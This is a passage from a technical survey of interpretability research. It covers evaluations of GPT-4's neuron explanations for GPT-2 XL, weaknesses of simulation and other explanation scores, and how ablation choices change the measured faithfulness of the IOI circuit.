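In symbols, the claim is τ(M′(b)) = τ(M(s)) for every pair of base prompt b and source prompt s. M is the model, M′ is the model with the replaced activation, and τ reduces the model's state to the relevant behaviour, here its next word. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the equation holds.

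Success on one task would be strong evidence for an explanation, but failure only lowers confidence in it, because another task might have succeeded. Failures are harder to interpret when the explanation is vague. A neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect numbers in an early layer or help compare them in a later one, and each role would need a different test. The team therefore used two tasks for each of six concepts, which together cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total.

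| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks | Example, with the expected answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Unit conversion; comparing two numbers | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | Verb tense; transitive or intransitive | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also played |
| Locations | 4% | Capital of a country; city of a landmark | The capital of Canada is Ottawa |
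| Names of people | 1% | Pronoun that agrees in gender; place where an official served | Alice didn't come because she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Verb tense; next day of the week | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is Thursday |
| Plural forms | 0.1% | Verb agreement; pronoun agreement | The cats ran away because they |

For every task they filled the template with at least 30 strings, confirmed that GPT-2 XL completed the resulting prompts correctly, and made 256 random pairs of base and source prompts. They replaced activations at the tokens that express the concept in the first 24 layers, and at the last token in later layers. This choice followed earlier findings about where a transformer's feed-forward layers process such information.

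### What the swaps changed

Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer as the explanation implied, so they also tested groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced the activations of the top K per cent, with K from 1 to 100. The first ranking used GPT-4's explanations and their scores, the second used how closely each neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test prompts, without using the explanations, and the third was random.

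The neurons picked by explanation did about as well as the random ones, so the explanations would not have helped someone choose which neurons to change when editing the model. Numbers were the one exception, where the explanations beat the random choice but still did much worse than the ranking by activation.

The ranking by activation did far better on all the tasks, which shows that the tasks could detect relevant neurons. It was expected to beat the explanations because it used the test prompts, so the comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence against the explanations.

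Replacing all the neurons in a layer had an effect in every task, and the effect was largest in the first layer. There, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still about 1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In the middle and later layers, replacing neurons worked only when it was done in several consecutive layers together.

The comparison is less informative for rarer concepts. Only 0.1% of the explanations concern plural forms, or about six neurons per layer if they were spread evenly, but the smallest group the team replaced was 1% of the neurons, or 64 in a single layer. Most neurons in such a group would have had explanations about something else, so the group was bound to look much like a random one. This may partly explain why numbers, the most common concept, did best. It can't be the whole reason, because verbs account for 9% of the explanations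 and did no better than chance.

### Whether the tests were fair

OpenAI claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, not that the neuron is active on all and only the strings the explanation covers. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and had GPT-4 write each explanation from the five that activated the neuron most. Such an explanation might be right about the strongest activations but wrong about weak ones, and Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero.

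Their own results address much of this. A probe on a single neuron just chooses a better cut-off than zero, and it raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. The low cut-off also favours the explanations on precision, because a neuron that isn't active above zero on "Thursday" won't be active above any higher threshold either. The neuron for "small or minor changes" responded to the opposite adjectives about as strongly as to the right ones, so its label fails on the weaker reading too.

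A better objection is that the figures of 0.64 and 0.50 depend on which sentences were tested. GPT-3.5's 20 examples count equally toward precision, however rare some of them are in real text, and recall depends on how many sentences of each kind the team included. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it matters exactly which sentences are in the test set. An explanation that covers the common cases could do badly on these tests and still be useful to someone browsing neurons.

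The intervention test goes further beyond what OpenAI claimed, since the explanations cover only what activates a neuron. A neuron could therefore have a correct explanation and no influence on the chosen task. Later researchers have largely accepted that what activates a neuron and what it does to the output are separate matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) distinguishes explanations of one from explanations of the other, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) scores descriptions on each separately. *FADE* (2025) found that descriptions based on a feature's output did worse on measures of what activates the feature and notably better on a measure of its causal role. Huang and colleagues can reply that the intended uses of such explanations, including editing models and checking them for safety, require knowing what a neuron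 does. On that view, the test shows that the explanations don't support those uses, whatever OpenAI meant by them.

A neuron may also matter only in combination with others. When the team swaps one neuron's activation from its value for 2023 to its value for 2000, thousands of other neurons keep their values for 2023, and the residual stream still encodes the original token. The measure of success is strict, because an intervention that makes 2001 more likely but leaves 2024 as the most likely prediction counts as a failure. So the result for single neurons doesn't prove that they play no part in representing the concept. But the explanations didn't help find the right group of neurons either, since groups picked by explanation did no better than random groups of the same size.

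OpenAI had already called the explanations imperfect, but Huang and colleagues found that even the few that scored well are unreliable. They thank two members of the OpenAI team, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, for discussing the evaluation framework with them. Huang and colleagues still consider the explanations useful for coming up with hypotheses, but they caution people who would base decisions on them.

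### Words as a medium for explanations

Huang and colleagues also doubt that natural language is well suited to explaining neurons. Several of the published explanations name a general concept and then a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" or "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". It is unclear whether the first neuron should respond to a question mark, or the second to 1995. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". One explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both.

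People usually settle such questions by asking what the speaker meant, which isn't possible with a file of finished explanations. Huang and colleagues had to decide in their own example that "between 2000 and 2003" includes both end years. A restricted form of English might reduce the ambiguity, but readers would need training to interpret it, so the team would prefer an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

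*Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes up this idea and describes features in a structured language instead of free text. It also measures how well a description fits the feature's causal role. It amplifies or removes the feature, has the model generate text, and has another model rate how well that text matches the description. This test is looser than an interchange intervention because it doesn't require one particular answer.

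Making explanations formally precise also has a drawback. GPT-4's explanation "small or minor changes" was wrong, but a person who read it and looked at a few examples could quickly work out that the neuron responds to size. A program that listed the adjectives would have been exact but equally wrong.

### Neurons as the unit

Huang and colleagues concluded from the intervention results that individual neurons are probably not the best unit for understanding what a model does. They expect the important structure to be spread over many neurons, and suggest attention heads and the residual stream as alternatives. Readers of OpenAI's announcement had immediately raised the same question. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a LessWrong forum thread, one commenter asked why a concept should line up with one neuron instead of some other direction in activation space. Another replied that the activation function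 treats each neuron separately, which gives the network some reason to use neurons individually, although single neurons often represent several concepts.

According to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao at OpenAI had also experimented with finding directions to explain in place of neurons, and two others had worked on scoring explanations by ablation. The observational test is evidence against neurons as the unit to explain, too, since no short explanation of a polysemantic neuron will have high recall, however good the model that writes it.

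### Later studies of the released data

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reused the released explanations to test this idea. PRISM writes five descriptions per neuron instead of one. It collects 1,000 texts on which the neuron's average activation is high, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) describe each cluster. The paper compared these descriptions with OpenAI's on 60 GPT-2 XL neurons, 20 each from layers 0, 20 and 40, chosen at random rather than for high scores.

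For each description, Gemini wrote ten texts containing the concept, and the team compared the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the AUC, the probability that a text with the concept activates the neuron more than an unrelated one does. A useless description scores about 0.5. As a check, the team also scored descriptions belonging to other neurons.

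| Descriptions | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's explanation | 0.64 | 0.56–0.73 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.61–0.69 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.78–0.91 |
| From other neurons, average of five | 0.52 | 0.48–0.57 |
| From other neurons, best of five | 0.65 | 0.56–0.74 |

The 0.85 that the PRISM paper emphasises is the score of the best of five descriptions, picked after all five were scored, while OpenAI's method produced only one. Picking the best of five descriptions written for other neurons already gives 0.65. On a comparable basis, OpenAI's explanations score 0.64 and the average PRISM description scores 0.65, which is practically the same. PRISM does produce one good description for many neurons, since 0.85 is well above the 0.65 for mismatched descriptions. But if the best description averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average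 0.60, which is not much better than chance. The result therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's single explanation often missed the best available one, but gives weaker support to the claim that each neuron responds to several distinct concepts.

The same paper reclassifies neuron 3815 in layer 47, which OpenAI had listed among neurons that scored well on random text and might be monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one concept. PRISM's descriptions for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. This might be a real correction, but OpenAI selected short passages by their single most activating token, while PRISM selects passages of up to 512 tokens by average activation, so its clusters can reflect the passages' topics as well as what activates the neuron. PRISM also always makes five clusters, even for a neuron that responds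 to one concept, and relies on their descriptions being similar in that case.

Other researchers have used the released activations without the explanations. In *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) listed the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each of the 12,800 neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. They consider OpenAI's focus on the very highest activations partly limited, because it misses the variety of tokens to which a neuron responds. To measure this variety, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors representing adjacent tokens in each neuron's ranking. The similarity averaged 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1, and rose towards the top of the ranking, to at most 0.48 and 0.55.

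If that trend is real, GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the most uniform part of each neuron's behaviour, which would make neurons look more uniform than they are and help explain the low recall that Huang and colleagues found. But the trend is modest. The fitted slope was positive for 80% of the neurons in layer 0 and 85% in layer 1, but statistically significant for only 34% and 45%. The method also ignores context, so a neuron that responds to whatever follows "on" would appear to respond to unrelated words.

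Researchers still test explanations on sentences written to fit them, but the tests are often easier. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) prompts a language model to write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. The first set should be literal examples that are sure to produce a high activation, and the second should be contrasting sentences with no connection to the explanation. Huang and colleagues had found many errors in explanations by starting from text that activated the neuron and checking whether the explanation covered it. With unrelated contrasting sentences, a neuron that responds to "drastic" as strongly as to "negligible" could still pass as a detector of small changes.

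## What the score on a neuron explanation measures

Among the 300 high-scoring explanations that Huang and colleagues tested, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate. The simulation score is the correlation between a neuron's simulated and actual activations over a chosen set of tokens. Large activations dominate the correlation, and the choice of tokens determines which mistakes can lower it. An explanation can therefore score well even if it omits most of what activates the neuron or includes much that doesn't.

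### An invented neuron

A hypothetical neuron responds strongly to fruit in recipes, weakly to other kitchen words, and not at all to fruit in gardening books. GPT-4 reads the passages with the highest activations, which are all recipes, and explains the neuron as "names of fruit". The test text is another recipe and a random passage, ten tokens in total.

| Token | Passage | Real activation | Activation predicted from "names of fruit" |
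|---|---|---|---|
| apple | recipe | 10 | 10 |
| pear | recipe | 8 | 10 |
| carrot | recipe | 2 | 0 |
| bread | recipe | 2 | 0 |
| bowl | recipe | 1 | 0 |
| knife | recipe | 1 | 0 |
| train | random | 0 | 0 |
| left | random | 0 | 0 |
| at | random | 0 | 0 |
| noon | random | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97, but the explanation covers only two of the six tokens on which the neuron is active, so its recall is 33%. The four missed tokens barely affect the correlation because the formula squares the activations. Their squared activations add up to 10, compared with 164 for "apple" and "pear".

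Precision is perfect here (the neuron is active on both fruits), but only because the test text contains no gardening passages. If the test also included six fruit names from a gardening book, where the prediction is 10 and the real activation is 0, precision would fall to 25% and the correlation to 0.26. A small random sample of text would rarely include such a passage, so the score would normally stay near 0.97.

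The gardening errors matter even if weak activations, such as the one on "carrot", matter little, because the explanation predicts the strongest activation where the neuron does not activate. The score can also miss a strong activation. If the neuron had an activation of 7 on the names of ships, the top passages and a few random ones would probably include none of those names.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for studying language models, gives a similar example in a blog post, about a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The post describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, meaning that it tends to let broad explanations through. OpenAI's team had already encountered a case of this kind, a "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao discovered and that is mentioned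 in the credits of Bills and colleagues.

### What OpenAI compared

Most neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample of text contains few activations to predict, and a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that holds across all text. According to the class notes from Bau Lab, OpenAI therefore reported two scores, one on random text and one on a mix of random passages and those that activate the neuron most. Scores on random text were low and fell in deeper layers. The "top-and-random" scores were more encouraging, but that test is easier and mostly concerns the neuron's strongest activity.

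In the same notes, OpenAI's team started from random directions in activation space, had GPT-4 explain and simulate each one, and then adjusted the direction by gradient descent to correlate better with the simulation. In layer 10 these directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons the original method had explained. That may mean directions are easier to explain than neurons, as many researchers believe. But the procedure optimised the directions for the score itself, so a high score is weaker evidence for them than for an unadjusted neuron.

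OpenAI's more demanding measure was ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and lets the network continue:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much the network's predictions change when the neuron takes its simulated activations, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron stays fixed at its average activation. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over token positions. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged and 0 if they change the predictions as much as the average does.

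Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. It also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. The agreement between the two scores is somewhat reassuring, but ablation scoring doesn't test whether the explanation describes what the neuron does to the output. The simulator only has to predict when the neuron is active, and the rest of the network produces the effect on the output. Huang and colleagues' swaps were a harder test because the concept in the explanation had to determine the new answer.

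### One neuron, three stories

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described the danger of relying on one source of text before OpenAI's project. The team ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and online novels through BERT, an earlier Google language model. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, whereas the GPT-2 neurons were hidden units in the feed-forward layers. The team picked some of these neurons at random and, for each, read the ten sentences with the highest values from each source.

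Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date, and those from the novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each pattern was clear, so anyone who had used only one source would have had a plausible explanation of the neuron.

To measure how common this was, two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top set or a random one. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons (80%), 27 of 33 from random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences (14%). Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Since random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons, a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the model uses that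 neuron to represent it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and a linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy. The sentences from one dataset that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other. Annotator error may also have contributed. The team advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets.

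*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this problem. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently, and uses The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of these datasets, although the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. OpenAI's excerpts came from GPT-2's own training data, which also reduces the risk of a narrow corpus, but five top excerpts are a small part of any corpus.

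### Scoring the released neurons again

Of the outside studies here, only the one by Huang and colleagues and *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* are reanalyses of OpenAI's work in the strict sense. The second used OpenAI's code, the same GPT-2 XL neurons, and the published explanations and scores. The rest tested the same kind of score on other networks, so they can show a weakness in the method but not that any particular published explanation is wrong.

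The prompt-tuning team wanted better explanations at lower cost. OpenAI's prompt listed every token with its activation, and the team tried simpler formats. One, called "summary", gave the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 writing the explanations, it raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 and used less than half the tokens. With GPT-4, it made no significant difference to the score.

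The team took neurons whose published score was above 0.35 and had GPT-4 explain them again with OpenAI's original prompt. The new scores averaged 0.23. The team couldn't use GPT-4 as the simulator and used a GPT-3.5 model instead, so the drop doesn't mean the replication failed. Some drop was also likely because the team had chosen the neurons for their high scores, and some of those were high by luck. Still, the result shows that a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as on the neuron and the explanation.

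Five members of the team also rated explanations after looking at the neuron's activations in OpenAI's viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. On neurons with published scores above 0.35, GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.37 out of 5. People can evidently be satisfied with an explanation even when a simulator predicts activations poorly from it. The study doesn't show whether the simulator was weak or the raters were lenient.

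### Cheaper scores

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues wanted scores that took little enough compute to use on sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of features. They worked with features from Llama 3.1 8b and Gemma 2 9b. Most features are active on very few tokens, so the team treated an explanation as a classifier that should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

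| Score | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicting the activation on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judging whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judging whether a passage activates the feature at all | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Whether the explanation makes activating passages easier to predict | not given | 0.34 |
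| Embedding | Whether the explanation and the passage have similar vectors | about $50 | 0.32 |

The costs are for Llama 70b as the scorer, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model. The last column compares each method's ranking of 81 explanations with the ranking from human ratings. Fuzzing agrees best with both the human ratings and simulation. Like simulation, it can give a high score to an explanation that names the right tokens but ignores the context they must appear in. Such an explanation can score badly on detection, so the team recommends using more than one score.

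They also tested how the choice of examples affects the explanations. They scored the explanations on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating passages. Explanations written from the top examples were good at ruling out the non-activating passages but missed many weaker activations. Explanations written from the whole range covered more of the activations, but some were too broad to be useful. Scoring only on top passages would not have shown this difference.

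Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages still makes precision look better than it would be in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature's activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of all relevant contexts. An explanation that picks out 90% of the activating contexts and wrongly picks out 1% of the others would look excellent in a balanced test. But if only one context in 10,000 is activating, fewer than one in a hundred of the contexts it picks out would be right.

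The team's intervention score measures whether an explanation fits the text that the model generates when someone changes the feature. This score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. One Gemma feature made the model write words about reputation, but its inputs had no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. A low score on such a feature may mean only that the explanation describes the feature's effects while the score tests its inputs, or the reverse.

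Other papers have since adopted detection and fuzzing. *Semantic Regexes* uses both, with 50 activating and 50 random examples per feature, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses them alongside simulation. Some papers still use correlation with real activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports it as evidence that its explanations improve on those written in a single pass.

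### Spoiling a correct explanation

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the measures used to score explanations. Their opening example is a neuron that is active on pictures of pets, tested on six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). Recall alone gives a perfect score to the wrong explanation "animal", since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but the precision of "animal" is only 0.5. Precision alone gives a perfect score to "dog", which is also wrong and has a recall of 0.67.

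The team turned this into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 measures, some from earlier work and some standard statistics that earlier work had not tried. Both checks start with labels marking the inputs that contain a neuron's correct concept. The missing-labels test removes half the labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. Either change should lower the score, and a measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. For neurons whose function is known, the team also checked how well each measure ranks correct explanations above wrong ones.

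| Measure | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of correct explanations (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs equally likely | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |

Correlation was the best measure when the inputs were a fair sample, but one of the weaker ones with top-and-random sampling, so the problem is mostly the sampling and not OpenAI's formula. The team's top-and-random version used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, an explanation twice as broad also covers another one in a thousand. The chance that the 25 random inputs include any of those extra inputs is about 2.5%, so the broad explanation and the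 correct one get the same score in nearly every sample.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI had scored highly. It probably explains part of the gap, but they inferred it from their own image and language models and did not rescore OpenAI's explanations. The tests are also easy to pass, as they acknowledge. A fall of 0.001 is enough to pass, and removing labels at random removes strong and weak cases alike. But in the fruit example, the missing cases are all weak, and the plain correlation is still 0.97.

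Their results are also relevant to the newer methods. Scores based on text that a language model writes to fit the explanation tend to favour narrow explanations, because some of the supposedly unrelated texts also contain the concept. The PRISM comparison uses a score of this kind, which may be one reason PRISM's best description out of five did so well. Their paper suggests combining such a score with a separate measure of recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues in the same group, makes a related criticism of crowdsourced ratings, which are unreliable because they typically cover only the highest-activating inputs.

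### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A high score might also reflect properties of language rather than of the trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of versions with random weights. Some versions had entirely random weights, one kept the trained token vectors, and one was the original model before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

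For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features, and the team scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, where random networks scored relatively low. That fits an earlier result from Anthropic researchers, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

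A random network can produce explainable features because its activations still carry information about which token it received. A feature that activates on only one token is easy to explain and score, whether or not it came from training. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the score had failed to do, using a simple measure of how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in random networks features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

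Heap and colleagues tested one model family with one explainer, and they recommend running a random network as a routine baseline, much as Li and colleagues did for their Othello probes. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Paulo and colleagues had reported that intervention scores for a trained autoencoder differ clearly from those for a random one, but the underlying language model was trained in both cases, so the result doesn't show whether the scores distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

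None of these studies ran the same check on OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons. However, the prompt-tuning paper reports that the 1,000 neurons with the highest published scores are mostly in early layers, which are closest to the input words, and OpenAI had found most of its well-explained neurons uninteresting. Both findings would be expected if many of the high-scoring neurons simply respond to particular words.

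## Measuring the IOI circuit again with different ablations

The best-known figure for the IOI circuit, that it reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to get this figure. Later researchers kept the published circuit but varied the mean ablation, and their scores ranged from about a fifth of the full model's logit difference to well over 100% of it.

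### Six choices in an ablation experiment

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices that researchers make, often without comment, when they test a circuit by ablation.

| Choice | Options | What Wang and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, features of a sparse autoencoder | Heads |
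| Kind of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, the value from another input, or an average over many inputs | Average over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or keep each head only at the positions the circuit names | Only at the named positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered input | Damage a normal run |
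| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

A node is a component such as an attention head. An edge is the direct connection from one component's output to one later component. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, which all later components read, so each component has an edge to every later one. Ablating a node changes what all later components read, while ablating an edge changes it for only one of them.

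The result expected of a good circuit depends on the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. When researchers run a normal sentence, performance should collapse if they ablate the circuit and survive if they ablate everything else. When they run an altered sentence and copy in activations from the normal one, the circuit's activations should restore the right answer, but the activations of all the other components should not.

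Ablating everything outside the circuit in a normal run and restoring the circuit in an altered run both measure how well the circuit reproduces the model, but they aren't equivalent. In the restored run, the circuit's heads send the correct information to every later component, including heads outside the circuit, which may pass it on. Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a normal run blocks those routes.

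### How the score moved

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating nodes. This left every head in the circuit able to read the output of every earlier circuit head. For example, the Previous Token Heads could affect the Name Movers directly, although the circuit has no such connection.

When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, its score rose to a median well over 100% and an average close to 150%. The circuit alone therefore separated the right name from the wrong one more strongly than the whole model did. This means the extra connections in the original test were, on balance, reducing the gap between the names. Ablating edges at specific token positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and in this test the circuit's behaviour was further from the full model's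 than in theirs.

Changing the replacement value had the opposite effect. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used resample ablation, which takes each replacement from a single sentence with three unrelated names instead of an average over many sentences. The drop was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation. An activation from one sentence may carry information about a specific wrong name and push the model towards it, while an average contains little information about any particular name.

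The same reasoning may explain why the score rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average. An average over one sentence is a resample ablation, and an average over a few is still noisy. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template. Miller's team suspects this came from a mistake in the code, which divided the requested number of sentences among the templates. With a larger sample, the original method would have given a score above 87%.

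Wang and colleagues had already seen how much the replacement value matters. In an early version of their work, they averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, in which one name always repeats. That average preserved the information that a name was repeated, though not which one, so ablating the heads that detect duplicates had little effect. The importance of those heads became clear when they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

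Treating all token positions alike when ablating heads and connections outside the circuit consistently lowered its score. The circuit also scored consistently higher on templates with the wrong name first ("John and Mary … John") than on those with the right name first ("Mary and John … John").

### How a circuit can recover more than 100%

The percentage in all these tests is the logit difference recovered. For a single sentence it is

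recovered = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

This percentage can exceed 100, because the circuit's logit difference can be larger than the model's if the circuit leaves out components that lower the right name's logit. It is negative if the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit and the model gives the right name the higher logit.

A score for a set of sentences also depends on when one takes the average. In this invented example, the circuit does somewhat worse than the model on two sentences and much better on a third, where the model does poorly.

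| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 400% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Here that gives (3 + 3 + 2) / (4 + 4 + 0.5), or 94%. For the same circuit and sentences, taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75 + 75 + 400) / 3, or 183%.

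The two calculations differ in how much each sentence counts. Writing Mᵢ for the model's logit difference on sentence i and Cᵢ for the circuit's,

ΣCᵢ / ΣMᵢ = Σ (Mᵢ / ΣMⱼ) · (Cᵢ / Mᵢ)

The original method therefore takes a weighted average of the single-sentence percentages, giving the most weight to sentences where the model separates the names most clearly. In the example, sentence 3 gets a weight of only 0.5/8.5, or 6%. The other method weights all sentences equally, so a sentence on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the result. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000% of the model's difference. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the published circuit scored substantially higher when they weighted sentences equally.

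They regard the average of percentages as the more natural measure, but it is sensitive to near-zero denominators, which is a good reason to prefer the median or the original method. Neither average shows whether the circuit matches the model on individual sentences. In the example, the circuit is off by 1.17 on a typical sentence, but the two average logit differences are only 0.17 apart (2.83 and 2.67) because the circuit's errors on sentences 1 and 2 partly cancel its error on sentence 3.

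The real circuit's scores also vary from sentence to sentence. Even with the original kind of ablation, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller's team concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average. A researcher who had helped the original team answer its reviewers also wrote that the circuit doesn't do well when scored by the average size of its error on each sentence.

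The averages can still be useful. If some of the variation in the model's logit difference is noise, a circuit that leaves out the source of the noise could still explain well how the model finds the right name. But that circuit can't also explain why the model does much better on some sentences than others.

### The ablation as part of the task

An ablation deletes only the information that differs between the normal activation and its replacement. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages that preserve the information that a name comes next, so their circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing activations with zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also contain whatever makes the model predict a name.

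Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of sentences alone doesn't determine which circuit is correct, because the ablation is part of what defines the task. Zero ablation is suited to studying how the model handles the whole sentence, and mean ablation to studying how it picks the name once it knows that a name comes next. The effect of mean ablation also depends on the data used for the average. Averaging over ordinary web text would remove most of what the IOI sentences have in common, so the effect would be closer to that of zero ablation.

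To show that this is a matter of definition and not of messy language models, the team used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because people wrote the program, they know exactly what each part does. One of these models reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in its second layer needs the position of each character, which it gets through an edge from the input.

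That edge carries only positions, which are the same for every string of the same length, so replacing its value with the value from another such string changes nothing. Resample ablation therefore leaves the edge out of the circuit. Zero ablation includes it, because setting the edge to zero erases the positions and breaks the model. Both results are right, and which one applies depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

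This may be less troubling than it sounds, because usually only one ablation fits a precise question. Miller's team largely agrees and advises researchers to say exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform. It also thinks some choices have a right answer, since a circuit described by its edges and token positions needs a test that ablates edges and separates positions.

The choice between mean and resample ablation is harder to settle, even for people who agree on the question and the sentences. Both can approximate the model's typical behaviour when the rest of the network receives irrelevant input. If y is the activation of the outside components and f(x, y) is the network's output, the goal is to estimate the average of f(x, y) over many values of y. Mean ablation computes f at the average of y, which gives a different number when f is nonlinear, and the network may never reach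 that average. Resample ablation uses real values of y but only one at a time, so it needs many repetitions to give a stable answer.

### Grading search algorithms on the published circuit

Researchers soon wrote algorithms to search for circuits automatically. In 2023, Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper, and colleagues tested how well three of these algorithms recovered known circuits. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating each edge in turn. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to find which components it can switch off while keeping the output close to the original. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component.

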